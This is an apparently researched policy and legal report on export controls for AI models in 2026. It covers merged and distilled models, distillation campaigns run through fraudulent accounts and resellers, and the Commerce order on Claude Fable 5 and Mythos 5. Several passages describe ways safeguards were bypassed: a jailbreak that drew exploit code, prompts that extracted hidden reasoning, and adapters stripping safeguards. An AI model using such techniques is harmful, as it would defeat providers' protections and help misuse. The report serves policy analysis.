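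A better approach is to assess the adapter and its base together and ask what the adapter adds to what the recipient already has. If it only translates legal documents, the firm can export it without a licence. If it supplies a dangerous ability that the base lacked, or removes safeguards from a base that was dangerous without them, the firm should need a licence. Export law already controls some machine parts this way, because they were specially designed for a controlled machine. The rule should also cover files that record only the difference between two models. In 2023 Vicuna's developers released it as a difference from Meta's LLaMA, because Meta's terms did not let them redistribute the original. Anyone with LLaMA could add the difference to its weights to get the full Vicuna model.

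### A merge of ten parents

Suppose a company merges ten models in equal shares. Four are American, three Chinese, two French and one Emirati. All ten are fine-tuned from the same published base model, which took 4 × 10^25 operations to train, and each fine-tune took 10^24 more. The United States controls the export of one of the American models because of its cyberattack capabilities.

Under a lineage test, the merged model is controlled because one of its parents is, and it would be even if that parent's share were only 1 per cent. If all four countries used such a test and each had listed one parent, the company could need four licences for one file.

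A content test modelled on de minimis would probably exempt the merged model. The controlled parent has a tenth of the shares, which is within even the stricter 10 per cent limit that applies to a few destinations. Most of that tenth is the common base, which anyone can download, so the parent contributes only a tenth of its own small changes. No one can tell from the percentage whether the merged model keeps the parent's skill at cyberattacks, and a company that wanted to preserve that skill could give the parent a larger share in the layers that matter most.

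The result of the compute test depends on how the company counts operations. Adding the ten parents' totals gives 4.1 × 10^26 operations, well over the 4E091 threshold. Counting the common base once gives 4 × 10^25 plus 10^24 for each parent, or 5 × 10^25, half the threshold. The second method is surely right, since nobody trained the base ten times. In a neighbouring provision on training data made by other models, BIS stated that no operation should count more than once. But the company can apply this method only if it knows that the parents share a base, which may not be documented.

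Testing how well the merged model can carry out cyberattacks gives a result that doesn't depend on which models it was made from. The state from which the company exports can run the test, so there is no need to divide one file among four countries. The company should declare all the parent models it knows of. If any of them is controlled, the authorities should presume that the merged model is too, until tests show that it no longer has the ability in question. An importing state that wants notice of the transfer could then receive one notification listing the ten parents and the test results.

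## Distilled models

A fine-tuned or merged model has weights derived from its parent's, but a distilled model may not. The distilled model, called the student, learns only from the outputs of another model, called the teacher. The student can start from random weights and have a different number of layers and a different vocabulary from the teacher. A law that controls a model's descendants and defines descent by weights does not cover such a student, even if the student learned nearly everything from the teacher.

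If a law counted learning from another model's answers as descent, almost every recent language model would descend from several others, because developers train on text from the web, where people have been posting AI-written text for years. The law would have to set a minimum amount of learning, and a regulator would have to measure it.

### How a student learns

In the fuller form of distillation, a program trains the student to match the probabilities that the teacher gives to every token in its vocabulary. At each point in the text, it calculates a loss, a number that shrinks as the student's predictions approach the teacher's:

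L = −Σ p(v) log q(v)

Here p(v) and q(v) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token v, and the sum is over the whole vocabulary. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the loss, which is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

Suppose the text is "The capital of Australia is". The teacher gives Canberra 90 per cent, Sydney 8 and Melbourne 2, while the student gives them 60, 30 and 10. The loss is 0.60 using natural logarithms, and would fall to 0.38 if the student matched the teacher exactly. The student learns from this one example that Canberra is the likely answer and that Sydney is a more likely mistake than Melbourne.

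The simpler form uses only the teacher's written answers. The student trains on them like any other text, and the loss at each point is −log q(y), where y is the token the teacher wrote. If the teacher wrote "Canberra", the loss is 0.51. Over many answers, the teacher writes each token about as often as its probabilities imply, so the average loss approaches the one in the first formula. A developer who can't see the probabilities can therefore compensate by collecting more answers.

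An API normally returns only text. Some providers also report probabilities, but only for the few most likely tokens, and a student model with a different vocabulary can't use them directly. API customers are therefore mostly limited to training on written answers, while the teacher's owner, or anyone who has downloaded an open-weight teacher, can also train on the full probabilities.

A customer can also have the teacher grade the student's attempts at problems, and train the student by rewarding good grades. The student's training data then need not contain any sentences written by the teacher.

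### How much ability passes over

DeepSeek published one of the clearest comparisons of distillation and direct training with its R1 model in January 2025. It collected about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning problems that R1 had worked through, and fine-tuned smaller published models on them. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 per cent on a set of thirty competition mathematics problems, against 79.8 per cent for R1. When DeepSeek instead trained the same base model by large-scale trial and error, without R1's solutions, it scored only 47 per cent. A distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 29 per cent, so a model's size limits how much it can learn from another model's solutions.

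DeepSeek owned the teacher model and could have trained the students to match its output probabilities, but it trained them only on text the teacher wrote. An API customer could do the same if the API showed the teacher's full reasoning, which American developers usually hide.

Training a distilled model takes little compute. The research group Epoch AI puts R1's fine-tuning dataset at about 6.4 billion tokens. By the standard formula, training a 32-billion-parameter student on that many tokens once takes about 1.2 × 10^21 operations, roughly one eighty-thousandth of the threshold in 4E091. Muennighoff and colleagues also used distillation, fine-tuning their mathematics model on 1,000 solutions from a Google model. The training took 26 minutes on 16 chips.

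Mathematics problems may make distillation look more powerful than it is, because they have checkable answers and the base models had already learned a good deal of mathematics. A student may also improve without a stronger teacher. Penligent, a software vendor, describes a July 2026 experiment in which researchers used DeepSeek V4 Flash to improve the financial reasoning of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b. A version trained on gpt-oss-120b's own hints did nearly as well, so some of the gain may have come from the training method rather than the teacher's knowledge.

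OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) describes a test of how much its models' hidden reasoning helps distillation. OpenAI trained copies of one student model on a teacher model's work in coding and defensive cybersecurity. One copy saw the teacher's exact reasoning, while the other saw what an ordinary user sees, including summaries of the reasoning. OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that the first copy usually did better after the initial fine-tuning. After further training, it stayed ahead only when both copies could use the most computation tested, and fell behind when they had less. Hiding a model's reasoning may therefore slow a distiller down, but the visible answers are still useful.

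### The disclosures of 2026

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, mostly on coding and the use of software tools, over 3.4 million to Moonshot, and over 150,000 to DeepSeek, some of which used Claude as a grader.

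Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation prompts with other customers' requests. A typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning, which looked harmless until variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

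Anthropic linked the accounts to the companies through IP addresses, traces of the computer systems behind the accounts, and request metadata, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Anthropic competes with all three companies, and it described this evidence without publishing the records. But according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report by the American think tank CNAS, OpenAI and Google have reported similar activity, though Google did not name the companies responsible.

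If 16 million exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens each, at four bytes per token, they would come to 32 billion tokens, or 128 gigabytes of text. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up about one terabyte, nearly eight times as much. The true amount of text may be much higher, because programs that write code exchange very long texts with the model. CNAS cites an estimate of 150 to 400 billion tokens by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, which would be 600 gigabytes to 1.6 terabytes. A company guarding its weights can set an alarm for a terabyte leaving its servers for one address, but the alarm would miss the same amount of text going out to 24,000 paying accounts.

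At an assumed price of $15 per million tokens, 32 billion tokens would cost $480,000, and Lambert's range would cost about $2 million to $6 million. A company could easily justify paying that if the answers saved it months of work.

In July, a senior White House official said Moonshot had covertly distilled Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3 (Johnson 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*). On 30 September, OpenAI announced in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* that it had stopped an effort to extract its models' hidden reasoning. The operators had manipulated the models into reproducing the reasoning, without breaking OpenAI's encryption. OpenAI linked part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot but offered no hard evidence for this (Johnson 2026, *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*).

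### What Chinese models owe to distillation

In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (September 2026), the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI called distillation the "critical core" of six Chinese companies' development work. The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, about seven months after DeepSeek released R1. The agencies may have had later updates of DeepSeek's models in mind.

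CNAS argues that even a third of the tokens in Lambert's estimate would exceed R1's fine-tuning dataset by orders of magnitude. A third would be 50 to 133 billion tokens, or 8 to 21 times the size of that dataset. But according to Anthropic's figures, DeepSeek was responsible for less than 1 per cent of the exchanges. If its exchanges were of average length, it collected roughly 1.4 to 3.6 billion tokens, fewer than the R1 dataset contains. The argument is much stronger for MiniMax, which was responsible for about four-fifths of the exchanges.

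These quantities are too small to replace the first stage of training, in which a model learns from trillions of tokens of ordinary text. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, and Lambert's highest estimate for all three companies is less than 3 per cent of that. Distillation more plausibly saves work in the later stages, when developers use much smaller sets of good examples to teach a model to reason, write code and use tools.

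The most direct test of how much distillation helps Chinese models would be to train the same model twice, with and without the distilled data. CNAS notes that outside analysts have neither the base model nor the data, and that the training would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models is also inconclusive. Chinese models do better on technical benchmarks than on abstract puzzles, perhaps because technical skills are easier to distil or because Chinese companies care more about them.

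The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reports that Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that distillation of US models had spread from universities into industry. In one case, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for a model from Alibaba's Qwen family. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with US models. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

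The documents establish that Chinese developers distil American models, but not that Chinese models would be far behind without distillation. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) favours sanctions but acknowledges that the public record does not show how central distillation is to any particular company.

### The responses so far

On 23 April 2026 the White House science office issued a memorandum accusing entities based mainly in China of industrial-scale distillation. The memorandum commits the government to sharing information with American developers, working with them on defences, and exploring ways to hold foreign distillers accountable, according to Just Security. It imposes no penalties. The memorandum's author, Michael Kratsios, acknowledged that distillers cannot reproduce the full abilities of American models, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting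 industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). He was concerned that their products could appear comparable on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

The main proposal in Congress is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), which would require the government to determine which foreign entities distil closed American models without permission and to publish their names. Officials would then have to decide whether to add them to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign parties that need a licence to receive American goods and technology. The President could also block their property in the United States. The Congressional Budget Office, in *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), predicted that more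 export licences would be refused but expected the bill to affect very few additional people and entities.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously on 22 April 2026. It had not become law by 15 November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged the government to pass it and seek Entity List sanctions against the Chinese laboratories. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said in July that such sanctions would be "on the table".

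A milder bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, followed on 22 October and went to the House science committee. It would have the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) work with industry to define distillation attacks and write voluntary standards for detecting and preventing them. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards* notes that the bill sets a deadline for publishing the standards once they are developed, but none for developing them.

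Providers have also been defending themselves against distillation. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that OpenAI takes action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week and shares warning signs with other providers. In the company's own tests, attackers recovered hidden reasoning from an earlier prompt in 54 per cent of attempts against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, but in 0.2 per cent against GPT-6.2 Astra. The newer safeguards do not protect the visible answers. The three American agencies recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, but if a provider suspects the wrong customer, a hospital or an engineer may get a worse answer without knowing it.

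A developer also can't monitor all use of its own models. CNAS notes that Amazon's cloud service sells access to Claude and promises customers not to share their prompts or answers with the model's developer. A distiller can spread its prompts over several such services so that each company sees only a fragment. Just Security adds that uncertainty about antitrust law discourages developers from sharing information with each other.

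At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitment, according to an American official quoted by The Straits Times. China has threatened unspecified "countermeasures" if Washington uses the distillation allegations to contain its AI industry, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). Beijing encourages distillation for use in manufacturing, though its documents contain no instruction to distil American models. Some Chinese developers have asked their regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of a foreign model from organised collection.

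### What the law could attach to

The bill in the House applies to the queries. It defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to build or improve another model. The definition covers only querying that gets around the owner's access controls, uses false credentials, or breaks terms that forbid such training. Officials may infer the purpose from the volume and timing of the queries, their concentration on particular abilities, or the use of coordinated accounts.

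The definition excludes permitted distillation, which is common. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, uses the term "authorized distillation" for distillation within a company or under a permissive licence. Wildeford notes in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that Google Cloud and OpenAI offer it to customers as a service. The exclusion makes sense if the purpose is to protect the owner's investment. But if the purpose is to keep an ability from an adversary, the exclusion leaves the decision to a private company, which could let a foreign customer distil its model without seeking government approval.

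The provider can also widen the definition by rewriting its terms. *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes critics who object to basing federal sanctions on private contracts that vary and change often. They would require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction. This would be a better test, especially because the bill's "entities of concern" include any foreign person who carries out an extraction attack, so a French start-up that broke one clause of a contract under its own name could be put on the same public list as a Chinese laboratory with thousands of false accounts.

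A rule on queries would barely apply to purchased conversations. Tom's Hardware reports that foreign developers have been buying logs of conversations that legitimate users had with American models through third-party services. Suppose a Brazilian homework app sells two years of its users' chats to a laboratory in Shanghai. The pupils asked real questions through an account the app had opened lawfully, and the laboratory never queried the model. The app may have broken its contract with the provider, but the laboratory was not a party to it. A prosecutor might argue that the sale made the earlier queries unauthorised, but this would stretch a definition written for people who collect the answers themselves.

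A rule on the dataset would cover the chats whoever asked the questions. It could require a licence to transfer more than, say, a billion tokens of a listed model's answers. But the rule would also cover a bank moving its customer-service records abroad, and a distiller could avoid it by splitting a collection into smaller parts. A size limit would also miss small, carefully chosen sets. A thousand solutions of 5,000 tokens each come to 20 megabytes, small enough to email. A published dataset would probably fall outside the export regulations, like other published technology. Permitted distillation would need an exemption. Without one, a customer with the model owner's consent might still need a licence to move the training data between its own offices.

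Officials would also struggle to recognise the answers, because plain text does not record which model wrote it. Companies would face a similar problem under American trade-secret law. A model's answers are usually not trade secrets, and a company would struggle to prove that particular answers gave a rival's model its abilities, according to *对抗性蒸馏”成新风险，美国拟立法打击AI“薅羊毛* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网.

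The law could instead control the student however the laboratory got its training data, whether by buying chats or by collecting them through false accounts. Someone would still have to prove that the student was distilled from the teacher. An American licence requirement would also come too late for a student trained in Beijing, since the ability would already be there. If the laboratory published the student, others could distil it without querying an American model. The rule would also cover permitted students, including a shop's small model for answering questions about deliveries.

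China could adopt the same rule and claim authority over American student models. Thinking Machines, an American company, generated early training data for its Inkling model using other developers' models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot, according to a South China Morning Post report cited by Tom's Hardware. It would be better to control a student only if it has shown a dangerous ability in tests, as with any other model. The teacher's identity might help officials decide which students to test first.

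The remaining option is to restrict the company. Export authorities already restrict named parties, and can do so without measuring how much of a student model came from its teacher. A company that distils with permission would not be affected unless officials listed it for some other reason. Officials could in principle use existing powers, which cover conduct contrary to American security or foreign policy interests, to list a company that buys chats. But the House bill would require them to consider listing it only if they treated the purchase as an extraction attack or found that the company also sold fraudulent accounts.

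Listing a company doesn't remove what its model has learned, and a laboratory that already can't buy the best American chips has less to lose from being listed. Blocking its property would hurt more, but Just Security warns that it could also cause trouble for American firms that build products on published Chinese models. The list should therefore be limited to companies that have engaged in large-scale fraud, with a public summary of the evidence for each.

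Regulating the seller of the chats would be more practical, because the seller is easier to identify than the pupils or the eventual student model. Since April 2025, American rules have restricted bulk sales of sensitive personal data, such as health and location records, to buyers in China and five other countries. Congress could extend these rules to bulk records of conversations with the most capable closed models. The extension would cover American services but not the Brazilian app. The app's provider could forbid the resale of answers in its contract and cut off services that ignored the ban.

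## Access to a model through an API

When an engineer in Toronto sends a prompt to a model in Virginia, the weights stay in Virginia and only an answer comes back. Emailing the weights to Toronto would plainly be an export. For seventeen years, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told companies that running software on an American server for a foreign customer was not an export. In June 2026 its parent, the Commerce Department, ordered Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign person use two of its models. That order presupposes that use can be an export.

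### What BIS told cloud companies

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formed its view on rented computing before anyone sold language models. In 2008 a company asked how the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) applied to computing capacity that customers rent over the internet. BIS (2009) replied in an advisory opinion, a letter that applies the rules to one company's facts. It said the rental fell outside the regulations because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. The provider therefore did not have to ask about a customer's nationality. BIS also did not regard the provider as the exporter of computation results that a customer took abroad, since the customer got the main benefit.

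BIS kept one limit, which covers services as well as goods. Americans need a licence to knowingly help certain countries build missiles, or to help anyone build chemical or biological weapons. A provider that knew its customer was designing a missile for one of those countries would need a licence to rent it a server.

In January 2011 BIS applied the same reasoning to a provider's own staff. A foreign network administrator working in the United States might come across controlled technical data that customers had stored on the provider's machines. BIS concluded that the provider did not need a deemed-export licence for the administrator, because the provider was not the exporter of that data. In 2013 BIS was still the only major American export agency with formal guidance on cloud computing, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2013).

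A third opinion, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), is the closest to the case of an AI model behind an API. A company asked about an online store whose customers run programs on remote servers and never download them. The bureau answered that this involves no export of software, because the foreign user sends data to an American server and gets processed data back. The company also asked about encryption programs that normally needed a licence for export to some foreign governments, and the bureau held that even those governments could use a hosted copy without one. An API for a language model works the same way, with a prompt as the data sent and an answer as the data returned.

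Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* pointed out that a foreigner who uses Photoshop on an American server uses it exactly as if it were on his own hard drive. The opinion can therefore look like a technicality, but the server's owner can still shut him out.

A hosted service can still involve exports. In the 2014 opinion, BIS warned that technology might still cross the border even if software did not. Some services also load a small program onto the customer's computer to improve speed, and National Law Review notes that this is a transmission of software under the EAR. An AI company's desktop app crosses the border in this way, but it contains none of the model's weights, so exporting the app does not export the model.

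The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2016) rewrote its definitions of export and release in a rule that took effect that September. Under BIS's *§ 734.15 Release*, a release happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or when someone passes these on in speech or writing. BIS explained that briefly seeing an item does not necessarily reveal anything, and that theoretical or potential access is not a release.

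The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, or compiled programs. If a software company in Seattle shows controlled source code to an Indian engineer in its office, it has exported the code to India, but giving her only the compiled program is not an export. The exclusion applies only inside the United States, so emailing the compiled program to Mumbai would be an ordinary export.

### The letter of 12 June

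Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic made it available only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, requiring it to apply for an individual licence before exporting, re-exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (quoted from Bloomberg in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). The requirement would last until further notice, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on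 Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*, the requirement covered sending a model out of the United States, moving it between foreign countries or within one, and releasing it to a foreign person in the United States.

The Anthropic directive was an is-informed letter, in which BIS tells a company that a particular kind of transfer now needs a licence. Such a letter takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that normally precedes a rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* reports that Commerce had sent these letters fairly regularly to stop chip companies from selling to particular Chinese customers. The Anthropic letter restricted transfers to nearly everyone outside the United States and millions of people inside it.

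Anthropic announced that the order covered every "foreign national". The letter used the legal term "foreign person", which is slightly narrower because the regulations exclude permanent residents of the United States. The term still covers a Canadian engineer on a work visa, even if she helped to build the model, and the order made no exception for Anthropic's own staff. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) observed that a control on the weights alone might lock out some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem.

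Lutnick relied on two legal grounds. The first, section 4817(b)(1) of the 2018 export control statute, lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Dawn, 2026). The second, section 744.22(b) of the EAR, lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

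Neither ground obviously supports an order this broad. The military-intelligence rule concerns named countries, but Lutnick applied it to Canada and France. The risk that a Russian officer could open an account through a company in Paris justifies watching for intermediaries more readily than excluding everyone in Paris. The law firm Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but it finds no precedent for a licence requirement on every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

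Section 4817 has its own procedure, which includes interagency and public-notice steps. On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed those steps, what evidence he had and whether other models had the same ability, according to the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to, S&P Global (2026) reports. He said BIS does not necessarily consult other departments on is-informed letters as it does on licence applications. His answer describes the agency's practice but does not settle what section 4817 requires.

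Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. It could not tell in real time which users were foreign, so it turned both models off for everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not restrict. Anthropic's other models kept running.

### Two accounts of the danger

Both sides agree that the order followed a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to do something its safeguards should block. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. The two sides disagree about how much this mattered.

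Rozenshtein summarises the government's account, as given by David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI. Sacks said a highly credible partner had shown that users could get past Fable's safeguards, and he described the result as making a cyber weapon operable. According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and it refused. He presented the export control as a last resort against a company that put a consumer product ahead of safety. Kessler later testified that the decision rested on the government's own assessment of the risk, not on a phone call, and that such assessments are the job of CAISI, the department's AI testing centre.

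Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the jailbreak as narrow. The company had received only verbal evidence from the government. It had reviewed a demonstration in which the model found a few minor, known vulnerabilities, and it said other public models could find them without any bypass. It added that testers had spent thousands of hours before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak, one that would unlock a wide range of attacks. Britain's AISI and the US government had taken part in that testing.

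After two weeks of review, Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every other model it tried could reproduce the single exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its less capable models. If so, the order did little to keep this particular ability from adversaries, since a hacker shut out of Fable 5 could have used another model just as well.

The government may have been worried about more than one task. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same model underneath, so a bypass that reached something mild could have been a sign that others would reach something serious. Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak. It says it set its classifiers, the smaller AI systems that screen requests, to block many harmless requests as well as dangerous ones, so a small bypass would probably reach only something harmless. Anthropic considers the Amazon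 finding an example of this. Outsiders cannot easily judge this without seeing the report and repeating the tests.

Each side also had reasons to describe the events as it did. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Earlier in the year, the government had put Anthropic on a national security blacklist after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Christakis's *The Anthropic episode* cites a New York Times report that some officials involved in the decision later considered the document behind the alarm misleading. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic. But DW reports that the government also asked OpenAI later that month to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to approved partners, so its concern was not confined to one company.

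The claim that Anthropic refused to act is harder to assess. Christakis cites reports that officials first asked for a voluntary withdrawal covering all users, including Americans, which fits Sacks's account. Anthropic did not address the point in its 12 June statement.

### How access came back

Mythos 5 returned before Fable 5. On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, that safeguards were now adequate for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported that night. Anthropic could now provide the model without a licence to the organisations listed in an annex to the letter. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, quotes the passage that extended this permission to foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic.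 Lutnick wrote that he had evaluated the "diversion risks", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). His other requirements stayed in effect, so Fable 5 remained subject to the controls, according to Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*.

For a few days, Mythos 5, which had weaker safeguards, was back in use while Fable 5, which had stronger ones, was unavailable to everybody. This makes more sense as an administrative decision than as a response to concerns about safeguards, because officials could list the organisations that would use Mythos 5, but nobody could list the users of Fable 5.

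On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the 12 June controls on both models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In return, Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports, Anthropic had promised to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke these commitments. Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but stops harmless coding requests more often. It says CAISI's testers found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

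Fable 5 came back worldwide on 1 July through Anthropic's own services, with the big cloud platforms to follow as soon as possible. Anthropic announced the same day that access to Mythos 5 was also restored, but that model had never been open to the public. A day earlier, the company had described restoring access only for a set of American organisations, and said it was still working with the government on access for other partners, including foreign ones. By then it no longer needed a licence to give foreign partners access, but they were still waiting because of its cooperation with officials.

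This explains most of the differences between published accounts. The legal control on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, and the public had no access to the model for about 19. Fortune (2026) rounds this down to two weeks, and DW rounds it up to three. S&P Global calls the outcome a partial reversal, which describes the letter of 26 June better than the complete withdrawal four days later.

### The argument that access is an export

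Commerce never had to defend the letter before a judge. The case its lawyers would have needed to make runs roughly as follows:

1. The two models are technology or software that the EAR cover.
2. Letting a person use a model releases it to that person or, if the person is abroad, sends it there.
3. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign person, or sending it abroad, is an export.

It would follow that Anthropic exports a model whenever a foreign person uses it, and that Commerce may require a licence.

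Weights fit the first premise well, and Rozenshtein regards them as the actual technology. But Lutnick placed the licence requirement on the models. Mayer Brown notes that Commerce had never treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use an item, and Lutnick did not identify the item. The definition includes the word "models", but has done so since at least 1996. A court could still accept the first premise by reading "model" as shorthand for the weights and the code that runs them. That reading would make the second premise harder to defend, because a user doesn't receive the weights or the code.

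For the engineer in Toronto, the second premise contradicts the 2014 opinion, under which a hosted program stays where it is. For a Canadian working in Boston, Commerce would have to show that reading an answer reveals the model's technology to him. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls this a considerable stretch, because the user never sees the weights, architecture or source code. Commerce might cite a clause in the definition of release that covers using "access information", such as a password. An API key is a kind of password, but it lets the customer query the model without giving access to the weights file.

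The Harvard Law Review expects the Commerce Department to fall back on an argument about distillation. If a user can reproduce much of a model's capability by training another model on its answers, perhaps the law should treat giving access to the model as transferring it.

Harvard Law Review answers with the rule on object code. A skilled programmer can, with considerable work, reconstruct something like the source code from object code, yet BIS does not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. It would be strange to treat the possibility of distillation more strictly. This reply works for the Canadian in Boston but not for the engineer in Toronto, because sending object code abroad is an export. The better reply in her case is that a distilled student model has its own weights, and she never receives the teacher's. The distillation argument also covers,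 at most, customers who collect answers in bulk, since the campaigns that Anthropic reported in February took millions of exchanges, whereas Lutnick's order covered a foreigner's first question.

The third premise is close to the text of the regulations and raises fewer problems, but it depends on weights being technology. If they counted as object code, even showing them to a foreign employee in San Francisco would not be a deemed export. BIS listed weights as technology in its January 2025 rule, and according to the Harvard Law Review, access to them is probably a release.

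Harvard Law Review considers the exclusion for published software a plausible way out for Anthropic. If using Fable 5 amounts to receiving it, then Anthropic had already given it to the public before the order arrived, even though the model is closed and Anthropic has published nothing. Commerce would then have to reply that Anthropic's terms restrict what users may do, or admit that offering access is different from handing over the model.

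The argument therefore fails for ordinary users under the rules in force in June 2026. The letter had a stronger case for employees who could open the weights, and for copies of the weights that Anthropic might send to foreign data centres. Congress also seems to have doubted that BIS could control access, because the House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January to give it that power. One chamber's vote is modest evidence, since legislators sometimes pass a bill only to remove doubt about existing law.

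BIS's opinions do not show that API access should be free of control, because they addressed rented servers and ordinary programs, which gave foreign users little they could not get elsewhere. A model that finds and exploits software flaws can give them more.

A rule about services would suit API access better than a rule about exports. The section that bars Americans from knowingly helping foreign missile projects has also covered support for military-intelligence users in certain countries since 2021. It applies whether or not anything crosses a border. Commerce could have used it against accounts linked to Chinese or Russian intelligence, though it would not have covered a Canadian law office. Treasury's sanctions on Russia also explicitly cover some cloud services. The Harvard Law Review doubts that sanctions law could have supported the whole order, partly because Congress has exempted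 "informational materials" from the statute behind it.

### The Legion suit

Legion LegalTech, an American litigation software company, sued the government on 23 June in the federal court in Washington. It had built its platform on Fable 5 and has employees in Canada. Legion claims a contractual right to use the model, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), and argues that Commerce exceeded its powers under the 2018 statute and others. It also argues that the model and its answers are informational materials. Legion asked the judge to cancel the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction in the meantime, The Next Web (2026) reports.

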